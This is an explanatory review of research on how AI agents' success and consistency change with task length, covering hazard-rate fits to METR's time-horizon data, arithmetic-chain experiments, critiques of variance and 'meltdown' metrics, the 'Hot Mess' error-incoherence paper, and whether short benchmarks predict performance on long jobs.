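Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that fitted curves to pass^4. On average, the pass^4 horizon, the task length at which pass^4 is 50%, was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent like A, the two horizons would be the same. An agent like B would need an 84% success rate on each run to pass all four runs half the time, so its pass^4 horizon would be 5.3 times shorter than its ordinary one if β is 1.

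An 80% horizon has the same ambiguity. It can mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success across tasks is 80%. In an analysis by Moss, which Zhao summarises, switching between these definitions changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's data. The hazard rate is an agent's chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If this rate is constant, an agent that is still on track is as likely to fail in the hundredth minute of human working time as in the first, and its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of 10-hour tasks,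 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. This is the same compounding calculation as before, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success at length t, s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter κ describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

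This analysis led Ord to change his mind and accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was convinced because every model had a κ significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The choice of curve matters most for reliable work. With a 10-hour 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate r is

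10 hours × (ln(1/r) / ln 2)^(1/κ)

For r = 80%, the fraction in brackets is 0.322. A constant hazard therefore gives an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. A κ of 0.6 gives 10 × 0.322^1.67, or 1.5 hours. The table adds a logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull curve:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 0.1% |
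| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 6.3% |
| Logistic | 1.5 hours | 69 seconds | 15.6% |

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task succeeds more often on very long tasks than an agent with a constant hazard rate and the same 50% horizon, but less often on tasks shorter than that horizon. So an agent that completes tasks that take a person ten hours half the time may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 30 seconds.

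The Weibull and logistic curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range, where most of the data is. In Hamilton's fits to real data, they differed even more at the extremes than in this example, with a Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

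Similar uncertainty exists outside software tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a constant-hazard curve and a logistic curve to results on mathematical programming problems. The two fits gave nearly the same ranking of the models. The paper treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model solves problems or why it fails.

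### A mix of easy and hard tasks

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall during a task, even if it is constant within every task. If the hazard did fall within tasks, it could mean that agents that get through the early steps have understood the problem and can recover from later mistakes.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. On easy tasks, its success rate halves with every 16 hours of length. On hard tasks, it halves with every hour. The last column shows the share of successes that the agent loses, on average, when tasks become one hour longer and reach the length in that row:

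| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Average success | Lost with the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 50.0% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 2 hours | 91.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% | 19.9% |
| 4 hours | 84.1% | 6.3% | 45.2% | 9.9% |
| 8 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% | 4.7% |

The average hazard seems to fall from 27% per hour to under 5%, although the agent does not become less likely to fail on any given task as it works. Hard tasks account for about a third of the successes at one hour. By eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the average is close to their low hazard.

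Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β of at most 1, and any Weibull curve with κ of at most 1, could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord takes as typical of AI agents.

The proof also shows that the hazard could rise within each task and still produce the same curve, if tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. A fitted κ of 0.6 means only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6, so it doesn't establish that agents recover from errors.

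If a published logistic curve has an 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is at most 1 and a mix of constant hazards could explain the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which is well below a quarter.

### Can repeated runs settle the question?

Repeated runs provide information that a single success rate per task leaves out. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so pass^2 at one hour should equal pass@1 at two hours. If the hazard falls, the second hour is safer than the first, and a single run must last more than two hours to carry the same risk. With a within-task shape of 0.6, pass^2 at one hour would equal pass@1 at 3.2 hours (2^(1/0.6)). If the hazard rises with a shape of 2, it would equal pass@1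 at 1.4 hours.

By the same reasoning, if the hazard were constant, an agent's 50% horizon would be four times the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. Merlet Echavarría's ratio is only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five on the older task suite and nine of ten on the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, this fell to three of five and none of ten. The apparent rise may therefore depend partly on how METR estimated human times for the other tasks.

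This method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But long tasks may be harder from the start, perhaps because they come with more files and longer instructions. An agent's hazard could then be constant within each task but higher in longer tasks, and its results would look the same as if its hazard rose as it worked. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they record only how each run ended.

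### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption with a task in which every step has a known answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step, it takes the next entry from each list and computes a × (current number) + b. For example, if the current number is 2 and the next entries are a = 3 and b = 1, the answer is 7. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference on those 24 steps must come from the rest of the prompt or from chance.

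In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments confirmed the effect. In one, gpt-oss-20b was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

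Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's success rate came from the longer lists. When Zhao lengthened the lists from 24 to 48 entries but still asked for 24 answers, the success rate fell by 11.5 points, although the prompt grew by only 144 tokens. Asking for all 48 answers then made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

The hazard also rose within runs for at least some problems. If it had been constant, a model with an 80% chance of completing the first 24 steps of a problem would have had a 64% chance (0.8²) of completing all 48. In the pilot, the success rate at step 48 was about 50 percentage points lower than this kind of calculation predicts. When the model received the correct 24th number and attempted steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. A developer might get a similar benefit by splitting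 a long job at points where a checker can confirm the work so far.

These results come from arithmetic lists, not tool-using agents. They show that the assumption can fail, but Zhao leaves open whether METR's longer tasks also start with harder material. Benchmark designers could test this by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and by using the opening parts of longer tasks as short tasks.

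### Models that read their own errors

An agent reads its own earlier output at the next step, so one error could make another more likely. For example, an agent keeping a running total of expenses might enter one amount wrongly. Even if the next entry doesn't depend on the total, the model now reads a record that contains a mistake, and may make more mistakes as a result.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan that a task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without reasoning first, but Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed relatively accurate even at turn 100.

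The effect may be smaller for the many current agents that use reasoning models than for the older models that showed it most clearly, but stability in one model family on one kind of task isn't enough to establish this. An agent's history also contains error messages, abandoned edits and tool output, which could affect the agent in other ways.

Zhao's experiments score each run only up to its first wrong answer, so they do not test whether models do worse after reading their own mistakes. For the same reason, earlier mistakes can't explain why the models did worse on the opening steps of longer tasks. Models may therefore have trouble with longer input even before they make a mistake, and reading their own mistakes may add to the problem.

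The effect matters mainly when an agent could still recover, because further errors can't lower the success rate if a single error already ruins the result. When the agent has a chance to find and repair the first error, each new error makes repair harder, and the success rate falls further below what the simple compounding formula gives for independent errors with repair.

### How precise are the horizon estimates?

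Statisticians have questioned the assumption in METR's logistic curve that equal ratios of human time represent equal increases in difficulty. Under that assumption, going from 3 to 30 minutes is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to all 26 models together. In their fit, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

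The jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI models than the next tenfold increase. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, and most of that rise was within the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, but the same growth can represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths.

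The flat stretch is also difficult to reconcile with a constant hazard per minute of human work. Under a constant hazard, a model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of half-hour tasks. If those tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, the success rate should barely change between them, and human time is a poor guide to how many chances a model has to fail.

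The human times are uncertain, particularly for long tasks. In METR's January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. In a later research note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, because when times contain errors, the tasks that appear longest tend to be the most overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

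Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter, because people who would have needed longer gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

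The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. Leading models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and fitting a logistic curve to those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR showed this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The new curve was steeper, which raised the predicted success rate on short tasks and lowered it on long ones.

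METR also tried other reasonable curves, including a Weibull curve and several that assume no fixed shape. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted held-out tasks best. This suggests METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model, which weakens any comparison of how quickly two agents become unreliable as tasks get longer.

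METR regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

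Errors in human task times affect trends less than they affect individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR switched from its 170-task suite to its 228-task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

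## Measuring how inconsistency changes with task length

Longer tasks can make an agent more or less consistent, because repeated runs disagree most when the agent succeeds about half the time. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, runs disagree more as the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 50% on longer tasks, then less as it falls further to 5%. To learn whether length itself makes runs disagree, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the falling success rate.

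### Ten models and four lengths of task

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, divided into four length groups with 33 tasks of each kind per group. They planned for each model to attempt every task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 runs finished. One harness is a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. The other adds a notepad that the model rereads at every step. The notepad never raised a model's average partial credit on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. The results below come from the plain loop.

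The researchers propose four measures:

- **Decay curve:** pass^k in each length group.
- **Variance ratio:** the variance of success rates across longer tasks, divided by the variance across shorter ones.
- **Partial credit:** the weighted share of a task's subtasks that the agent completes.
- **Meltdown point:** the first step at which the variety of tools in the agent's recent calls jumps above a threshold.

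Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The table shows six of the models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% ± 4.0 | 89.9% ± 5.6 | 78.8% ± 8.6 | 66.7% ± 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% ± 4.5 | 96.0% ± 3.5 | 78.8% ± 8.1 | 79.8% ± 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% ± 5.1 | 92.9% ± 4.5 | 84.8% ± 7.1 | 79.8% ± 7.6 |
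| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% ± 8.6 | 47.5% ± 9.1 | 22.2% ± 7.6 | 34.3% ± 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% ± 8.6 | 44.4% ± 9.6 | 37.4% ± 9.6 | 54.5% ± 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% ± 8.1 | 9.1% ± 5.6 | 2.0% ± 2.5 | 8.1% ± 5.6 |

The researchers define the decay curve with pass^k, but their published curves plot pass@1. The curves therefore show that success falls as tasks get longer, but not whether repeated runs agree less. Models with similar slopes can also lose very different shares of their successes. DeepSeek V3 loses about 4.7 points per length group and keeps most of its successes, while Llama 3.1 8B loses about 5.9 points per group and two-thirds of its successes.

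Partial-credit scores decline more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. From short to very long tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. In one coding task, which involves a slow database query, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. Averaging these scores doesn't measure consistency, which would require reporting how much the score varies between runs of the same task. The published tables don't include this variation.

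### What the variance ratio measures

The four strongest models had variance ratios between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six had ratios between 0.26 and 1.26. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability, not instability, and advise users to prefer models with both a high ratio and high success on long tasks.

But the ratio mostly reflects average success rates. If each task counts as one pass or fail, the variance across tasks is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of runs on short and medium tasks and 83.2% on long and very long ones. With these rates, the formula gives a ratio of (0.832 × 0.168)/(0.933 × 0.067), or 2.24, close to the reported 2.49.

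| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Ratio from p(1 − p) | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

For all ten models, the ratio calculated from average success falls within the 95% interval of the reported ratio. The ratio therefore adds almost no information beyond a model's success rates.

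The ratio can even fall when an agent becomes less consistent, because it compares different tasks rather than repeated runs of the same task. Agent A, which always solves the same half of the tasks, has a variance of 0.25 across tasks, the largest possible. Agent B, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, has a variance of only about 0.083 with three runs per task. A model that behaved like A on short tasks and like B on long ones would be far less consistent on the long ones, but its variance ratio would be 0.33, as if variation had decreased with length.

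Researchers could measure inconsistency directly from the same runs by counting, for each task, how many of the three possible pairs of runs ended differently, then averaging over the 99 tasks in a length group. The standard error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change with task length.

### Meltdowns and loops

Khanal and colleagues describe a meltdown as a shift from coherent progress to behaviour such as looping or contradicting earlier observations. To detect it, they calculate the entropy of the last five tool calls, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of those calls. They flag a run when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

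| Last five calls | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Read, read, read, read, read | 0 bits |
| Read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 bits |
| Read, read, write, write, run | 1.52 bits |
| List, read, write, run, read | 1.92 bits |
| List, search, fetch, write, run | 2.32 bits |

A sequence of tool calls must include at least four different tools to exceed the threshold. An agent that keeps calling one tool scores zero, whether it rereads the same file or changes the inputs slightly each time, although the researchers name the second pattern as a typical meltdown. An agent that lists a folder, searches the web, fetches a page, writes a file and runs a test can be flagged even though its work is sensible. The harness also stops a run if the agent makes an identical call three times within six steps, so many short loops end early without being flagged.

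DeepSeek V3's meltdown rate rose from 4% on short tasks to 19% on very long ones, and MiniMax M2.5's rose from 4% to 13%, while most other models' rates stayed near zero. The researchers suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns. Alternatively, the stronger models may just use a wider mix of tools.

Part of the rise also comes from the measure itself. It compares two windows of five calls, so it needs about ten calls, but a successful run of a typical short task lasts only three to six steps. The researchers planned to check the threshold against hand-labelled runs but left this to future work, so nobody knows how many flagged runs had actually broken down.

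### Does the ranking change with length?

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass@1 on short tasks but only the fourth highest on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues cite this as evidence that short tests can mislead people who choose a model for long tasks. But GLM-4.5 Air led by only one short task. The reported percentages correspond to 94 of 99 tasks for GLM-4.5 Air, 93 each for Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and 92 for DeepSeek V3, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Another table in the paper lists GLM-4.5 Air's short-task pass@1 as 91%, which already puts it fourth. The tables may differ because one counts each task once and the other averages all three runs.

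There is better evidence that GLM-4.5 Air declines more than the other leading models. On very long tasks, it is 13.1 points behind the next model, a little over twice the standard error of the gap. Much of the difference comes from web research. Across the two groups of longer tasks, GLM-4.5 Air passed 50.0% of web research runs, while the other three leading models passed about 80%. It passed 77.3% of runs in coding and 90.9% in document processing.

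Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on short tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on very long ones, about three times the standard error. Llama passed 68.2% of runs in web research and Qwen 27.3%, but both passed only about 12% of runs on the longer coding tasks. Llama's lead on very long tasks may therefore reflect skill at web research more than an ability to sustain long work.

### Faster or slower than compounding?

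Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones, so a model with a short-task success rate of p should pass p⁴ of long tasks. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33.0%, but the model passed 22.2%.

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this formula predicts. Mistral 24B passed 62.6% of them, against a predicted 29.5%. The average across all ten models was 50.5%, against a predicted 45.6%. The claim fits medium tasks better, since six models fell below the prediction of p² for those tasks. Average success did not fall between long and very long tasks.

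A success rate that falls steeply at first and then more slowly resembles the falling hazard rate that Ord accepted for METR's data. A mix of easy and hard tasks could explain both patterns. Longer tasks can also be harder at each step, which would make success fall faster. The researchers used different tasks at each length, so their results can't separate these effects.

The harness may also have caused some failures on longer tasks. It stopped runs after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens and capped output at 2,048 tokens per step. If the input limit counts every token the model reads, including text it rereads, an agent whose conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per step would reach the limit at step 15. Successful runs of one long coding task typically take 15 to 25 steps. The limits can't have stopped most runs by the strongest models, which passed about 80% of very long tasks, but the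 researchers don't report how many runs reached a limit.

The researchers attribute the decline to clustered errors, but at the same average error rate, clustering makes a perfect run more likely. Their data on early failures suggest a different explanation, which is that many of the very long tasks were probably difficult from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Only about a third of its runs on very long tasks failed, so roughly three-quarters of those failures came before any subtask was complete. The subtasks run from easiest to hardest, so these runs failed before completing the easiest one.

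Splitting long tasks into short ones, as the researchers recommend, is not enough by itself. With a 92.9% success rate on each short task, DeepSeek V3 would complete four in a row 74.5% of the time, less often than it completes a very long task. If a perfect checker allowed one independent retry of each part, the figure would rise to 98%.

### Steady and varying errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models fail the same way on every run or differently each time. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether future systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to cause unpredictable accidents. They split a model's error into a part that stays the same across runs (bias squared) and a part that changes (variance), and call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence".

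On SWE-bench Verified, they ran each task 30 times and recorded which of its tests passed. For a single test with pass rate p, the error splits as follows:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the steady part of the error and the second is the varying part. Dividing the varying part by the total error, 1 − p, gives p. If a test passes in 15 of 30 runs, the error is 0.50 and the varying part is half of it. If the test passes in 27 runs, the error is 0.10 and the varying part is 90% of it. The agent is more consistent in the second case, since two runs disagree on the test 18% of the time instead of 50%, but its error-incoherence is higher.

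When a task has several tests, the share of error that varies between runs equals the tests' average pass rate, weighted by how often each test fails. Suppose a task has one test for the bug and 99 for existing features. The agent never fixes the bug, and in one run out of 30 it also breaks the existing features and fails all 99 of their tests. It fails the task every time, so its outcome is consistent, but 74% of its error varies between runs.

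When Hägele and colleagues sorted coding tasks by the average number of actions taken, the varying share of error rose with length for o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Total error rose too, so a higher success rate can't explain the increase. The varying share also rose with the length of reasoning on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Tasks with longer runs are usually harder, so the researchers also split each task's runs at their median length. The longer half had a higher varying share, although the two halves had similar scores.

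This comparison controls for the choice of task but doesn't show that length causes the variation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the run, because repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80. Runs may therefore be long because they went wrong in different ways. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget on science questions, accuracy improved and the varying share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning that the researchers allowed therefore had a different effect from extra reasoning that arose during a run.

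Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower varying share of error on easy general-knowledge questions and a similar or higher share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these models grew, both their steady and varying errors fell, but the steady error fell faster, so the varying share rose.

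### Objections to the "hot mess" results

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A nearly perfect model can have a high incoherence score if its few errors vary, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments, but accepts that the paper could have reported a real result about length.

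In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also accepted that they had overstated some of their claims about AI safety. They maintained that the link with length was extremely robust, and noted that the varying share rose with size or perceived intelligence in two of their three main comparisons. One of those two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations, which is weak evidence about repeated runs of an agent.

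*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the split at the median. A short chain of reasoning may support only one answer to a question, while a longer chain could support several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, not because the model becomes incoherent. This objection is strongest for multiple-choice questions, but many bugs can also be approached in several ways. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

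### Designing a study of length

A better study would give an agent the same steps in a short task and a longer one, as Zhao did with arithmetic chains. Zhao sent the requests in random order as a single batch, so a busy server could not mainly affect the long tasks.

In the pilot, the short and long versions of each problem shared their first 24 steps. The model got these steps right more often in the short version for 65 problems, more often in the long version for 17, and equally often for 18. If length made no difference, each gain would be as likely as an equal loss. To test this, Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the differences 20,000 times, which almost never produced an average difference as large as the observed one. Checking each step also showed where failures increased. In a later experiment, the model's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24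 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. If extra length raises success by 20 points on half of the tasks and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the average change is zero. To detect this, Zhao estimates the average squared change in success rate. If a task has K successes in n short runs and K′ in n long ones, its estimate is

[K(K − 1) + K′(K′ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)] − 2KK′/n²

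The formula corrects for chance differences in the number of successes. With eight runs at each length, six successes at one length and four at the other give an estimate of exactly zero, while eight and two give 0.54.

Researchers could give coding agents a project with four stages, each with its own tests. Some runs would receive only the first stage, and others all four. In both cases, the first-stage tests would be run on a copy of the code saved after that stage, so any difference in results would come from the longer assignment, not from harder work.

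Tracking how consistency changes with task length requires a measure that doesn't simply follow the success rate. One option is to divide the share of run pairs that disagree by 2p(1 − p), the share expected at success rate p if every task were equally hard. Agent A would score 0 and agent B would score 1. Suppose an agent passes 90% of short runs, with 9% of pairs disagreeing, and 70% of long runs, with 21% of pairs disagreeing. Disagreement more than doubles, but the score is 0.5 at both lengths, so the increase is no more than the lower success rate would produce.

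Researchers need to run each task more than three times to find out which tasks become inconsistent. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time, while eight runs will do so less than 1% of the time. Extra runs can be inexpensive with cheap models, since Khanal and colleagues estimate that their whole study cost $80 to $120.

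Step and token limits should be high enough at every task length that they rarely end a run. Researchers should report how often the limits do end runs and how many planned runs finished in each length group. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their pass@1 by up to 15%.

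## Whether short benchmarks predict long use

People who choose an agent for long jobs often have only short benchmarks to go on. Relying on them assumes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A long job consists of parts that resemble the tasks in the benchmark.
2. The agent is as likely to succeed at each part during the long job as it is when it attempts that part alone.
3. A person or an automatic check catches mistakes before they ruin later parts.
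4. The benchmark's checker accepts the same results that users would accept.
5. An agent that does well on the benchmark will therefore do well at the long job.

Suppose a job has 20 parts and the agent succeeds at each with 95% probability. With no checks, it completes the job 36% of the time. If a perfect check after each part allows one independent retry, the figure rises to 95%. If the check catches only four in five failures, the figure is 79%, close to the 82% that an unchecked agent would reach with a 99% success rate on each part.

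### Are long jobs made of short tasks?

Some long jobs divide into short tasks. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. These projects were very well specified. A C compiler, for instance, has to follow a published standard, and developers can test it on hundreds of existing programs.

Developers ask coding agents for a wider range of work than most benchmarks test. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts). Requests for new code and for debugging each made up 12.1%. SWE-bench Verified tests only whether an agent can change code correctly, so it measures the ability to explain code only indirectly.

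The kind of work can matter as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of staff requests to check on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. A benchmark made up mostly of one kind of task would poorly predict performance on the other, even if its tasks were the right length.

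### Does an agent keep its skill in a longer job?

Models with higher scores on short tasks have also completed longer ones, which is the best evidence that short benchmarks predict long use. Some capabilities still improved exponentially on the longer task suite in METR's November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Short benchmarks have therefore been a useful guide to progress over several years. They are less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because part of the link comes from newer models being better at most things. Nguyen and Fithian also found that some tenfold increases in task length are much harder for AI models than others, so progress on short tasks can't be extended to longer ones at an even rate.

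Some experiments contradict the premise that short benchmarks predict long use. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the task was longer. Agents in SlopCodeBench also did worse as they extended their own earlier code, although the later rounds may have been harder.

An agent can also solve a long task on one run and fail it on another. METR's earlier suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra writes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. One success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

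### Can anyone catch the mistakes?

A good checker can make up for much of an agent's inconsistency. It did so in the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who could score each program within minutes, although only a third of the agents' gains carried over to data from a later year. Many decisions in long projects have no such test, and their results may take months to appear.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated the test designs of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

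These results suggest that agents are weaker where success is hard to define, but they don't isolate the effect of feedback, because designing a useful test may be harder than most programming tasks. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same task with immediate, clear feedback in some runs and delayed or vague feedback in others. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks where success is hard to define.

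A plausible reason for the difference is that benchmarks tend to consist of the kind of work that models can most easily be trained on. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can recognise success. Benchmarks also need answers that can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

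### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A task's automatic tests may not check everything a user wants. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, developers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and the changes covered 95 tasks and five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had originally accepted, without knowing which changes came from an AI.

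The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were somewhat inconsistent or their standards had changed. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

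Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem properly, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. The tests missed the first two problems. Poor quality matters less to someone who needs a small program once, but it can make a project harder to extend over months of work.

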